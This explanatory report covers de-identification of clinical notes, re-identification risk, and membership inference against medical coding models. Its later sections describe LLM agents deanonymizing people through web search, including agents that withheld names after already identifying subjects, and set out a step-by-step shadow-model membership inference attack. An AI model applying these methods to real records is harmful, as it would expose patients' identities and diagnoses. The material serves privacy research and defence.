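In practice, missed identifiers cluster. A tool that doesn't recognise a surname will often miss it every time it appears, and an abbreviation used only at one hospital can go undetected in thousands of notes. For a given recall, clustering puts the same number of misses in fewer notes, so the table probably overstates the number of affected notes. It also concentrates the risk on particular patients and clinics.

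Clustering also limits how much combining tools can help. In Burkin's development test, the language model missed 4.4% of identifiers and the tagger missed 13%. Both missed 1.3%, compared with the about 0.6% expected if their misses had been independent. Palacios and colleagues compared their four best language models on notes from Texas Children's Hospital and found that all four shared 20.3% of the misses, mainly partial dates and local names.

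Some misses also matter far more than others. Of the 6,901 names in Kuo and colleagues' records, only 31 belonged to patients or relatives, and nearly all the rest belonged to staff. A surgeon's name left in Ms Calloway's summary would narrow the search for her, but her own name would identify her directly. Dates dominate the overall scores because they are so common, making up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes. A tool can therefore have high overall recall and still miss many of the details that best identify a patient.

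### Tools do worse away from home

In an earlier study by Moore and colleagues, cited by Burkin, a tagger trained on the i2b2 2014 notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, while two dictionary tools found 97%. Developers had built both dictionary tools on notes from that same hospital, so the result doesn't show that dictionaries are better in general. Philter, a dictionary tool developed elsewhere, found 68%. On radiology reports from a Toronto children's hospital, the tagger found 14% of names and the best dictionary tool found 57%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the tagger had learned to associate names with the top of a note, beside the record number, where they usually appear in the i2b2 notes.

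Burkin's final test compared several tools on 1,307 Beth Israel nursing notes, which contained 889 identifiers, and on 494 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, in which Burkin had filled the blanks with 29,023 invented identifiers. Burkin fixed the tools, measures and main comparisons in advance, but had already seen earlier results on both sets of notes.

| Tool | Type | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
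|---|---|---|---|
| deid | Rules and dictionaries, developed on these nursing notes | 97.3% / 72.6% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| Philter | Rules and dictionaries | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn | Trained tagger | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| Burkin's precision-first version | Rules and a local language model | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| Burkin's recall-first version | Rules, tagger and a local language model | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |

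The recall-first version missed only ten identifiers in the nursing notes, so at least 99% of those notes had no identifiers left. It missed 1,371 in the discharge summaries, or nearly three per summary. The results differ this much despite similar recall because the nursing notes are short and contain less than one identifier each on average.

Almost all the misses in the summaries were names that Burkin had put into ambiguous blanks. Where the surrounding words made a blank's original content clear, the recall-first version found 99.96%. Those cases are probably too easy, because the tool can use the same clues that Burkin used to fill the blanks, such as "Dr" before a surname. The ambiguous blanks may be too hard, since invented names do not always fit the sentence. Recall on the original notes could lie anywhere between the results for these two groups.

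Burkin also counted an identifier as found if a tool removed any part of it, so "Ruth [removed]" would be a success. Philter scored 99.4% under this rule, although it removed only 83% of the identifiers' characters in the summaries. *TIDE 2.0* uses a much stricter test, which requires the right label and at least 80% of the identifier. Its tagger, the one from SHIELD, had a recall of 0.88 on Stanford notes and 0.77 on i2b2 2014. The full tool covered 99% and 95% of identifier characters, respectively, regardless of label. These differences in scoring make recall figures from different studies hard to compare.

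SHIELD is a test set of 1,381 Stanford notes, chosen to cover a wide range of patients and types of note. A language model suggested the identifiers, two people reviewed each note, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The tagger found 94% of the dates and 88% of the patients' names but only 55% of the locations, and none of the four large language models exceeded 66% on locations. A town like Port Alder is among the details that current tools are most likely to miss. The tagger's results differed most between datasets for hospital names, where it found 79% in the Stanford notes but only 39% in i2b2 2014.

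Kuo and colleagues tested nine models on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from hospitals in Oxford. Microsoft's hosted de-identification service did best, with a recall of 0.950 and a precision of 0.928, but it still did worse than the clinicians. Another tool, AnonCAT, at first found only 24% of the phone numbers, because it didn't recognize the hospitals' formats for internal extensions and pagers. Training it on local records raised that to 99% but lowered its recall for names.

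### When the answer key is wrong too

Researchers calculate recall by comparing a tool's output with identifiers that people have marked by hand. If the people and the tool miss the same identifier, it doesn't count as a miss.

Palacios and colleagues encountered this problem in 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models did much better than the older tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 96.0%, compared with 75.9% for Stanford's earlier TiDE, which was run without its usual list of each patient's details. The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged them all to be identifiers, mostly local abbreviations and the names of buildings and operating theatres.

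The 49 items involved 22 different terms. Marking every occurrence of those terms in the ten notes with the largest discrepancies added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already marked. Sonnet's recall on those ten notes was 97.2% against the original key but 84.7% against the corrected one. Recall against the corrected key rose to 98.1% when the instructions named the hospital's own kinds of identifier and warned against removing too much.

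Palacios and colleagues chose the notes where the key looked worst, so its error in the other 90 is probably smaller. They also wrote the improved instructions after studying mistakes in the same notes. A new hospital would have to find its own local terms before expecting a similar gain. A language model that removes "too much" may be a good way to find them.

An answer key also includes only the identifiers its makers chose to label. Moore and colleagues found that datasets differ on whether a profession, a year on its own or an age under 90 counts as an identifier. A tool scored against Safe Harbor could leave "ferry pilot" in Ms Calloway's summary and still get a perfect score. Even a tool that looks for such details finds them less reliably than direct identifiers. *Morpheus* (2026) tested a Greek tool on 500 synthetic discharge summaries and reported recall of 98.5% for direct identifiers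 and 93.4% for quasi-identifiers.

### Whose details get missed more often

Some patients can be less well protected than an average suggests. Zambare and colleagues trained taggers on notes with American identifiers, then replaced those identifiers with names, addresses, phone numbers and other details typical of five other language backgrounds. BERT's recall fell from 0.99 to 0.83 for French identifiers, 0.80 for Mandarin and Hindi, 0.77 for Spanish and 0.75 for Bengali. The 70-billion-parameter language model stayed between 0.95 and 0.97 but removed more ordinary text. Recall for men's and women's names usually differed by less than 0.05.

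The test exaggerates the gap that patients in one hospital would face, because it changed names, addresses and phone numbers all at once. A patient in Boston with a Bengali name still has a Boston address and an American phone number. But a tool that misses a patient's surname in one note will tend to miss it in the others, so even a smaller gap could expose the same people repeatedly.

More varied training data largely fixed the problem. When Zambare and colleagues trained the taggers on identifiers from all five backgrounds, recall was at least 0.99 for each. It stayed at 0.95 or higher even when they left the tested background out of training. The same program again generated the fake identifiers for both training and testing, so recall may be lower on real names.

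Hospitals may find it hard to compare groups of patients in this way using their own notes. Palacios and colleagues did not do so because the details that would define the groups were among those they were removing.

### Medical content that disappears

Removing too much text is safer for privacy but can damage the note. For example, a tool might mistake the "Wilson" in "Wilson's disease" for a person's name and change the diagnosis to "[removed]'s disease". Replacing the name with a surrogate (a realistic fake name) would be worse, because "Parker's disease" reads like a real diagnosis and readers might not notice the change.

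Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, reviewed the research on de-identification with language models and found only one earlier study that had measured how much clinical information is lost through mistaken removals. They then ran three tools on each of two collections, and a physician and a computer scientist examined 500 mistaken removals per tool. On MIMIC-III discharge summaries, 50% of the mistaken removals by Llama 3.3, a large language model, changed clinically relevant information. The figure was 53% for a trained tagger and 89% for Deidentify, an older tool that combines a tagger with rules. On Canadian referral letters, Llama had the highest rate, at 18%, compared with 3% to 4% for the other tools. For each tool on each collection, physicians rated at least two-thirds of the losses as serious.

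These are percentages of the mistaken removals. Llama wrongly removed about 1.7% of the ordinary words in the MIMIC summaries, and Deidentify about 1.1%. Multiplying these rates by the physicians' percentages shows that each tool destroyed clinically relevant information in a little under 1% of the ordinary text. On this evidence, newer language models are not especially destructive, at least on discharge summaries.

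Some language models rewrite the entire note, so they can also add false information. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, one small model from Google, Gemma 7B, invented medical history, including an injury a month earlier. If a hospital trained a coding model on such notes, the text would describe an injury that the patient's codes did not include. Another small model, Llama 3 8B, found 99% of the identifiers, but only 8% of what it removed was identifying. The researchers didn't notice the larger models inventing anything. Burkin's tool keeps invented text out of the note by having the language model only list the identifiers. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original note and ignores any that aren't there.

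### What this does to coding accuracy

In *Towards Medical Billing Automation*, Crowson, Alsentzer and colleagues (2023) tested how de-identification affects models that assign level-of-service codes, which American clinics use to bill for a visit according to its complexity. They used 31,115 notes on new patients from four specialties in one health system. Four models trained on the original notes chose the right code in 74.8% of cases on average. When a tool replaced names, dates, ages, places, professions and other details with labels, models trained on the altered notes were right in only 48.3% of cases.

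That is no better than always choosing the most common code, which was assigned to 48.1% of the notes. Crowson and colleagues suggest that the original models may have used shortcuts, such as learning which doctors tend to bill at which level. If so, de-identification removed information that a coding model shouldn't rely on. The tool may also have deleted useful context.

Neither explanation fully accounts for such a low score. The four specialties bill very differently. In ear, nose and throat, 69% of the notes had the third of the five levels, while in cardiology 46% had the fifth. Always choosing the most common code for each specialty would have been right about 52% of the time, and the specialty should be easy to identify from the medical text. The models trained on de-identified notes did worse than 52%, so something may have gone wrong in the cleaning or the training.

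Level-of-service codes also differ from ICD codes in that they depend on how much work a visit involved, while ICD codes depend on what was wrong with the patient. Ms Calloway's fracture is just as clear without her name. The MIMIC results are more relevant. Those coding models learned from notes with placeholders instead of identifiers, and the best classifier in Wang and colleagues' comparison still reached a micro-F1 of 0.596, so de-identified notes are good enough to train a coding model. Outside researchers cannot use the original notes, so they cannot measure how much better the same model would do with them.

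Aghakasiri and colleagues examined a more direct measure, which compares the ICD codes a model predicts from a note before and after de-identification. It agreed poorly with the physicians' judgement of how much clinical information each note had lost. One reason is that many losses, such as a change to the patient's family or employment history, matter to a doctor but usually leave the codes unchanged. A note can therefore lose much of its medical value and still be nearly as useful for coding.

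When de-identification removes text that matters for coding, it probably affects particular codes. A tool that mistakes the "Wilson" in "Wilson disease" for a surname will remove it from every note about the disease, and the model will then have to learn the code, E83.01, from indirect clues such as the drug trientine. The disease is so rare that this would hardly change micro-F1. To measure the effect of de-identification, a hospital would have to train the same coding model on the original notes and on the de-identified notes, then compare the scores for each code.

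## Can a patient be recognised from a de-identified note?

Some patients can be recognised from a de-identified note, and the odds depend mostly on what other information the person trying to identify them has. Researchers who held a hospital's own patient files matched 9% of de-identified notes to the right person. Another team, which used fewer details and a larger pool of patients, estimated a success rate of 0.34%. Outside research, reports of anyone identifying a patient from de-identified notes are hard to find. However, language models that search the web can now identify people from other kinds of text for a few dollars each, so past experience may be a poor guide to the current risk.

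### The governor and the voter roll

In a linkage attack, someone matches the details in a nameless record against a second source that has names. The standard example dates from the 1990s, when the Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts released insurance claims for about 135,000 patients. It had removed names and addresses but left each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for $20. The roll listed the same three details beside each voter's name, so she could find the hospital record of the state's governor, as El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) recount in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*.

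Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, credit this work with shaping Safe Harbor, which removes the birth date and most of the postcode, so the same match would fail on a Safe Harbor file. They also cite Sweeney's estimate that the three details together single out 87% of Americans. HHS says only "more than half".

A record that matches a named person may still belong to someone else. El Emam and colleagues point out that a clerk may have mistyped a birth date, the list of names may be out of date, and several people may fit the same record. An attacker therefore has to confirm the match some other way, perhaps by contacting the patient or a neighbour. This is one reason to distinguish a unique re-identification, where a record matches exactly one named person, from a group re-identification, where it matches a few. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor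 Data* treats both as privacy problems. It also describes a later attack in which Sweeney re-identified hospital records released by Washington State, some of which mentioned venereal disease and drug dependency.

### Diagnosis codes as a fingerprint

Medical details can identify a patient, just as the personal details in Sweeney's attack did. *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy* (Loukides, Denny and Malin, 2010) compared the diagnosis codes of each of 2,800 Vanderbilt patients in a genetic study with those of 1.2 million patients. More than 96% of the 2,800 had a set of codes that nobody else shared.

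A patient can be recognisable without having a rare disease, because a combination of common conditions can itself be rare. Suppose a patient has five unrelated conditions, each of which affects one patient in 20. Only one patient in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, would have all five. Real conditions tend to occur together, so more patients than that would share all five, but a list of common codes still soon becomes unusual as it grows. Ms Calloway has Wilson's disease, which about 40 people in a population of 1.2 million would have, and it is very unlikely that two of them broke a wrist falling from a ladder at a dock.

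Loukides, Denny and Malin tried two common remedies. Replacing codes with broader categories lowered the share of identifiable records by less than 2%. Deleting codes worked only if they deleted more than 99% of the three-digit codes in ICD-9, the edition then in use.

This matters for any dataset that pairs notes with codes, including all training data for coding models. De-identifying the text leaves the codes unchanged, and in MIMIC-IV each patient's codes accumulate across admissions. Replacing them with broader codes would barely reduce the risk of re-identification, and a model trained on broader codes could not learn to assign the detailed ones that hospitals use for billing.

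But to link a name to a unique set of codes, someone would need a second file containing both the name and the codes. Ms Calloway's insurer, the hospital's billing staff and anyone who has stolen a claims file would have one. Such thefts are common. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) cites 725 American health data breaches in 2023, covering more than 133 million records. A thief with her claims would already know her diagnoses, but matching them to the summary would add details the codes leave out, such as her work and her family.

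### An attack on scrubbed notes from New York

Readers can also infer deleted details from what remains in a note. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage". Even without the birth date and postcode, a reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman and probably lives in a wealthy area. The researchers argue that medical facts and seemingly harmless ones both depend on who the patient is, so both can indirectly reveal the patient's identity after the identifiers are removed.

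They tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system. Philter, the rule-based tool, removed the identifiers. The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, to predict each of six facts about the patient from the remaining text. They used 80% of the patients for training and kept 10% for the final test.

| Fact to predict | Possible answers | Could a voter roll supply it? |
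|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | Yes |
| Home area | 6 (the five boroughs, or elsewhere) | Yes, from the address |
| Income of the home postcode | 2 (above or below the median) | Yes, with census figures |
| Type of insurance | 2 (public or private) | No |
| Year of the note | 10 | No |
| Month of the note | 12 | No |

The model predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. It predicted the month only slightly better than chance, but it beat chance on all six facts even with just 1,000 training examples.

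The simulated attacker then filters a list of patients by the predictions and picks one of the remaining names at random. If the filtered group contains n people and includes the right patient for a share G of notes, the chance of success is G × 1/n. For example, if the group includes the right patient for 10% of notes and has 30 people, the chance is 0.10 × 1/30, or about 0.33%.

The attacker can also accept more than one guess for a detail, such as the two most likely boroughs or the three most likely months. This makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also makes it larger. Jiang and colleagues tried all 5,760 combinations, and the best had a success rate of 0.34%. That is about 37 times the best rate from always guessing the most common answers, which was 0.0091%.

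The researchers also measured how much different parts of a note reveal about the patient's borough, using AUC on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect prediction.

| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis alone | 58.6 |
| The scrubbed note | 78.4 |
| The original note | 82.8 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two rows that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. The numbers do not support that, because they concern only the borough, and the original note also contains the patient's name, which is far more identifying. It is also unclear what the model learned from the scrubbed notes. Philter may have missed some place names, or the model may have learned the writing style of each of NYU Langone's three sites rather than anything about the patients' lives. Most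 of these doubts do not apply to the diagnosis result, but 58.6 is a weak signal.

### Does the 0.34% apply to a whole country?

Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 of them are exposed. Whether this extrapolation is valid depends on how many patients were on the attacker's list, because a longer list leaves more people in each filtered group.

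The paper does not state the length of the list, but it describes the attack as covering about 17,000 patients, the 10% set aside for testing. Guessing from a list of N patients has a 1/N chance of success. This holds even if the guesser always picks from the same smaller group, because having fewer names to choose from is offset by the lower chance that the group includes the right patient. The reported success rate for guessing was 0.0091%, or about 1 in 11,000. That is fairly close to 1 in 17,000 and far from the 1 in 170,000 expected for the full dataset, so the list almost certainly contained only the test patients.

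At a success rate of 0.34%, the attack would name about 58 of those 17,000 patients correctly. If the list were ten times as long and the patients were similar, each group would be ten times as large and the success rate a tenth as high, so the attack would still name about 58 patients correctly.

| Patients on the list, each with a note | Chance of success per patient | Patients correctly named |
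|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (the test) | 0.34% | about 58 |
| 170,283 (everyone in the study) | 0.034% | about 58 |
| 278 million (all city residents) | 0.00002% | about 58 |

The figure of 800,000 would therefore be right only if the attacker had about 16,000 separate lists of 17,000 patients each, together covering every city resident, and knew which list each note belonged to. The same objection applies to their estimate that about 170 patients in MIMIC-IV could be re-identified.

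Such short lists exist for individual hospitals. Patients of small hospitals are probably easier to identify, because someone who knows that the notes came from one small hospital has far fewer candidates to consider than someone who knows only the state. Everyone who uses MIMIC knows that its patients were treated at one hospital in Boston, so removing place names from the notes does not hide where they were treated.

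The attacker in the experiment also had two advantages that would be unusual in practice. The first was a large set of scrubbed notes from the same hospital with the right answers attached, which the model needed for training. The second was a complete list of patients with the date of each note and the patient's type of insurance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could use voter rolls and stolen data instead. A voter roll doesn't include the note's date or the patient's insurance type, and without them the number of possible combinations of answers falls from 5,760 to 24.

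Jiang and colleagues reply to such doubts that a stronger attacker would do better. A person would check social media instead of picking a name at random from the final group, and an AI agent could search the web for every clue in the note. This is a fair point, because the experiment did not use age, occupation or diagnosis to filter the list, although Safe Harbor generally allows all three to stay. It would have identified Ms Calloway only as a woman from outside New York with a certain kind of insurance, without using the words "ferry pilot". So 0.34% is not an upper limit, even for a list of 17,000. But Jiang and colleagues did not test the stronger attacker, and even if one exists, that would not justify multiplying the weaker attacker's success rate by 278 million.

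The 0.34% rate is also an average, so it could mean that every patient faces a risk of about 1 in 300, or that a few are easy to identify and the rest are safe. For this reason, *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each document before release. A simulated attacker uses a language model to extract clues and ranks the candidates, and the method then calculates a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. The hospital withholds or further edits any document whose shortlist is too short. The paper mentions one benchmark used by Ontario's privacy commissioner, a risk threshold of 0.09, which is equivalent to hiding each patient among about 11 people. Jiang's average is far below this threshold, but the risk for a summary like Ms Calloway's might not be.

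### The 9% result

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, had much more success at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. They trained one language model to turn a de-identified note into a vector and a second to do the same for a patient's profile, so that each note was close to its own patient's profile. For each new note, the system picked the closest profile instead of predicting facts and then filtering a list.

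The notes came from patients with heart failure. The researchers de-identified them with three tools and trained a new attacker for each. ClinicalBERT, a trained tagger, protected patients best. It masked everything it flagged as identifying, which was more than 20% of the text, but the attacker still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient.

The profiles came from the hospital's own files on several thousand patients. They could include the medical record number, date of birth, street address, postcode, sex, race, date of death and the date and time of the note. An outsider would rarely have all this. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot identify anyone whose profile is missing and that it needed tens of thousands of other notes for training.

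They also chose notes that suited the attack. During development, when they used each patient's first note, the system matched only 5% correctly. They then picked the notes that repeated the most details from the profile and gave the model more of each note, and its accuracy on the training notes reached 90%. The 9% therefore applies to notes that were unusually full of identifiers to begin with, and an average note would probably be harder to match.

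About half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, sex and city were enough because no other patient in the database shared all three. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the city, which the tool had missed, so this match is not evidence that a note can meet the standard and still identify the patient. The study does not report how many of the 9% would have remained if the tool had removed everything Safe Harbor lists.

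On the other hand, the attacker was weak. It sometimes failed to match notes in which the record number was still visible, and it gave some wrong matches a confidence score above 95%. Its two models had between 100 and 130 million parameters each, very small by current standards. A better attacker with the same files would presumably have identified more patients. The result is most relevant to recipients who already hold files on the same patients, such as an insurer or the hospital's billing company.

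### What the known attacks add up to

People who consider the risk small often rely on a review by El Emam and colleagues, who searched for attacks published up to October 2010 in which someone had actually re-identified people. They found 14, six of which involved health data.

| Who identified the patients | Patients identified | Did the data meet a HIPAA standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, United States (the governor) | 1 of 135,000 | No |
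| Researchers, United States | 79% of 550 | No |
| Expert witness in a court case, United States (a cancer register) | 18 of 20 | No |
| Broadcaster, Canada | 1, total unknown | No |
| Researcher, Canada | 1 of 3,510 | No |
| Researchers working for HHS, United States | 2 of 15,000 | Yes, Safe Harbor |

The average success rate for health data was 34%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 74%. Even a precise average would mean little, because some of these people wanted to find one particular patient and others wanted to find as many as they could. Defenders of de-identification cite the last row, two in 15,000 or 0.013%, which is the only rate in the review for health data cleaned to a recognised standard. With just two successes, the true rate could plausibly be almost four times higher or about eight times lower.

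A 2015 *Correction* by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. According to the full statement, all four authors also advise governments and businesses on de-identification. They had a professional interest in finding that it works, but they concluded that the evidence was too thin to judge it either way, and they advised data holders to add contracts that forbid re-identification. One of the four, Bradley Malin, also co-wrote the study that found 96% of patients unique by their codes. The two findings are compatible because a record can be unique without anyone being able to link it to a name.

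Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) apply this evidence to notes in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. They report that only six attacks on health data have been publicised, none of them on clinical text, and give the same rate of 0.00013. These findings all come from the 2011 review, so the count was more than 14 years old at publication. Another review, cited by Behre and colleagues, found 30 successful attacks on data of all kinds published between 2011 and 2016. Morris and colleagues had also attacked clinical text before the 2025 paper, though with the hospital's cooperation. Still, Behre and colleagues found so few attempts on patient data that they had to widen their search to other fields.

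Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk of re-identification is very low when hospitals de-identify notes and keep them in a secure data environment. They multiply three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker can tell the missed identifier from the realistic substitutes around it, and that the attacker can get access to the notes. They estimate that the second and third are close to zero. The result depends heavily on the third, so it is of little use for judging the risk when a hospital sends notes elsewhere.

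Ford and colleagues' formula also covers only missed identifiers. They describe a second route to re-identification, through unusual facts about a patient, such as living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They say that nobody can calculate the risk from such facts in free text as they could in a table. One of the authors works for Akrivia Health, which processes mental health records for research.

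### Do few reported attacks mean a low risk?

Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which supplies the MIMIC notes, found no reports of anyone re-identifying patients from publicly available health data between 2016 and 2021, according to the hospital's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022). Ford and colleagues likewise know of no patient re-identified or harmed through MIMIC-III or through the sharing of health data in the United Kingdom.

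This does not show that the risk is low, because nobody knows how many people have tried to re-identify patients or whether their successes would have come to light. If an insurer or employer secretly matched a record to a patient, the patient would have no way of finding out. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer register, and observe that nobody would publish the details of such a case. Most of the attackers in their review were researchers, who had a reason to publish.

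Publication can also make the risk look larger than it is. Failed attacks are less interesting to write about, and people are less likely to attempt attacks on well-protected data. Behre and colleagues cite Xia and colleagues, who argue that risk estimates are generally too high because they assume very capable attackers and complete lists of names. Jiang's experiment assumed a complete list, and the Weill Cornell attacker had a profile for every patient.

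Criminals who want medical secrets can steal or buy records that still have names on them, which is easier than working out who a de-identified note describes. This is a better argument for a low risk of re-identification than the lack of reports. The Boston researchers judged that risk extremely low compared with the risk of a data breach. The argument is persuasive for large-scale crime, but it applies less to someone, such as a relative, colleague or journalist, who is curious about a particular patient and already knows a few facts about them.

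The record suggests that large-scale re-identification of de-identified health data has not been common, but it contains almost no information about targeted searches for unusual patients. It also comes mostly from a period when identifying someone from a page of text took a skilled person several hours.

### Agents that search the web

Language models have sharply reduced the effort needed to identify a person from text with the names removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent summaries of 338 people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and account handles. The agent searched the web and correctly named 67% of them. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost $1 to $4. The researchers point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues,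 so the main change is the lower cost.

These people were easier to find than most because they had all publicly linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on real interviews with scientists about their use of AI, from which Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who described their past research.

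In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 versions of such an attack on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three openly available models could identify 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training. When six of the agents reported high confidence, 89% to 97% of their answers were correct, so an attacker could discard the less confident answers and keep a fairly reliable list.

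Wen and Li tested standard de-identification on a sample of interviews whose subjects the agents had already identified. After they masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one agent still identified the subject in 85% of the interviews. Replacing the identifying facts with false ones worked better and halved the average success rate, though some agents treated the contradictions as transcript errors. Instructing the agents to respect privacy cut their success rate from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it had already identified the subject.

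These rates probably overstate what agents could do with hospital notes. Each invented interview drew on its subject's public profile. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The scientists were easiest to trace because they had described their published research. Few patients publish their diagnoses, and a typical discharge summary contains laboratory results and drug doses that no search engine could connect to a person.

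Ms Calloway's summary is not typical. An agent could run the same searches as the British regulator's "motivated intruder". It could find the hospital from the surgeon's name, which Safe Harbor leaves in, because hospitals usually list their surgeons online. None of this requires a stolen file, a list of patients or technical skill.

Lermen's and Wen's experiments did not use clinical notes, so it is unknown how many real patients are this exposed. A hospital would be well placed to find out, because it knows which patient each note describes. But an agent that searches the web sends details from the notes to outside companies, so the test itself could reveal who the patients are.

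## What does a trained coding model reveal about the patients in its training notes?

How much a trained coding model reveals about patients depends mainly on what it produces. A classifier produces only codes and their probabilities, so nobody can read a note out of it, but someone who already has a patient's note can often tell whether it was in the training data. A language model produces text, so it can also repeat passages from its training notes or disclose a patient's diagnosis. The most serious leaks researchers have found came from a language model trained on notes that still contained patients' names, and it was not a coding model.

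### How membership inference works

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It is possible because a model usually fits the notes it was trained on a little better than new ones, so it tends to give their correct codes higher probabilities.

Suppose a classifier gives I10, the code for high blood pressure, a probability of 0.97 on Ms Calloway's summary if the summary was in its training data, and 0.80 if it was not. The loss on a correct code is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that code, so the loss here would be 0.03 if the summary was in the training data and 0.22 if it was not. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds up a note's losses over all the codes and guesses that the note was in the training data if the total is low.

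This attack makes many mistakes because some notes are easy to code whether or not the model has trained on them. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced a better method, in which the attacker practises on substitute models. Applied to a coding model, a simple version would work like this:

1. The attacker collects coded notes similar to the ones the developer used.
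2. The attacker trains a substitute coding model, called a shadow model, on half of them.
3. The attacker runs all the notes through the shadow model and labels each set of probabilities "in" or "out", depending on whether the note was in the training half.
4. A second program learns from these examples to tell the two groups apart.
5. The attacker runs Ms Calloway's summary through the real coding model and gives the probabilities to the second program, which estimates whether her summary was in the training data.

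Shokri and colleagues tried the method on models trained on Texas hospital discharge records and were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running such a test takes some statistical skill, but AI agents can now do it from written instructions for less than a dollar, as Eniolade found in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

A model can reveal something about a patient without leaking it in this sense. A coding model learns that patients who take trientine usually have Wilson's disease, so anyone who knows that Ms Calloway takes it could use the model to infer her diagnosis. This inference would work just as well if her summary had never been in the training data. Shokri and colleagues set such inferences aside and measured only the extra risk to a patient from being included in the data.

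### A direct attack on a coding model

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, attacked a classifier that used label attention to assign the 50 most common ICD-9 codes. The classifier was trained on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The attack used the classifier's probabilities for all 50 codes to estimate whether a summary was in the training data.

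The attack had an AUC of 0.79. Its advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.47, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. For example, an attack with this advantage could flag 70% of the notes that were in the training data and 23% of those that were not.

Sarkar and colleagues repeated the attack with fewer and shorter notes. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

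| Training notes | Maximum length in tokens | Attack AUC | Attack advantage | Coding micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,066 | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 8,066 | 1,500 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 4,033 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

Shortening the notes weakened the attack but also made the coding less accurate. Halving the number of notes weakened the attack about as much, with almost no loss of accuracy. The second result is surprising because models usually fit a small training set more closely than a large one. It may therefore not hold for other coding models, most of which also train on far more than 8,066 notes.

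De-identification did not stop the attack because it only hides whom a note describes, and the attack tests whether the model was trained on the note's text. An attacker with Ms Calloway's original summary could delete her name and dates, as the hospital did, and run the rest through the model.

The test favoured the attacker. Sarkar and colleagues trained the attack program on the coding model's own outputs for notes they already knew to be in or out of its training set. An outsider would have to train a shadow model on other notes to imitate the coding model, and would probably do worse. The attacker also saw the probability of every code, whereas a tool that displays only its suggested codes reveals less. Sarkar and colleagues advise developers not to publish a model with full access to its probabilities if membership in its training set is sensitive.

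Training on synthetic notes made from the real ones barely weakened the attack. The researchers extracted key phrases from 4,033 summaries, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a new note around each set of phrases, and trained the classifier on the new notes. The attacker's advantage on the real summaries fell from 0.37 to between 0.32 and 0.35, while micro-F1 fell from 0.69 to between 0.66 and 0.68. A synthetic note with enough medical content to be useful for coding also seems to keep most of what the attack detects.

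### When does membership alone do harm?

An attacker who wants to know whether Ms Calloway's summary was in a training set must already have the summary, and so already knows that she has Wilson's disease, broke her wrist and stayed at the hospital. Learning that the hospital also used her summary to train a coding model adds almost nothing to this.

Membership in the training set matters more when the developer chose the patients for a reason that the note does not mention. Suppose a hospital trains a model on every summary for patients of its addiction clinic, including summaries of unrelated stays. Someone who has a patient's summary from a knee operation and finds that it was in the training set learns that the patient attended the addiction clinic.

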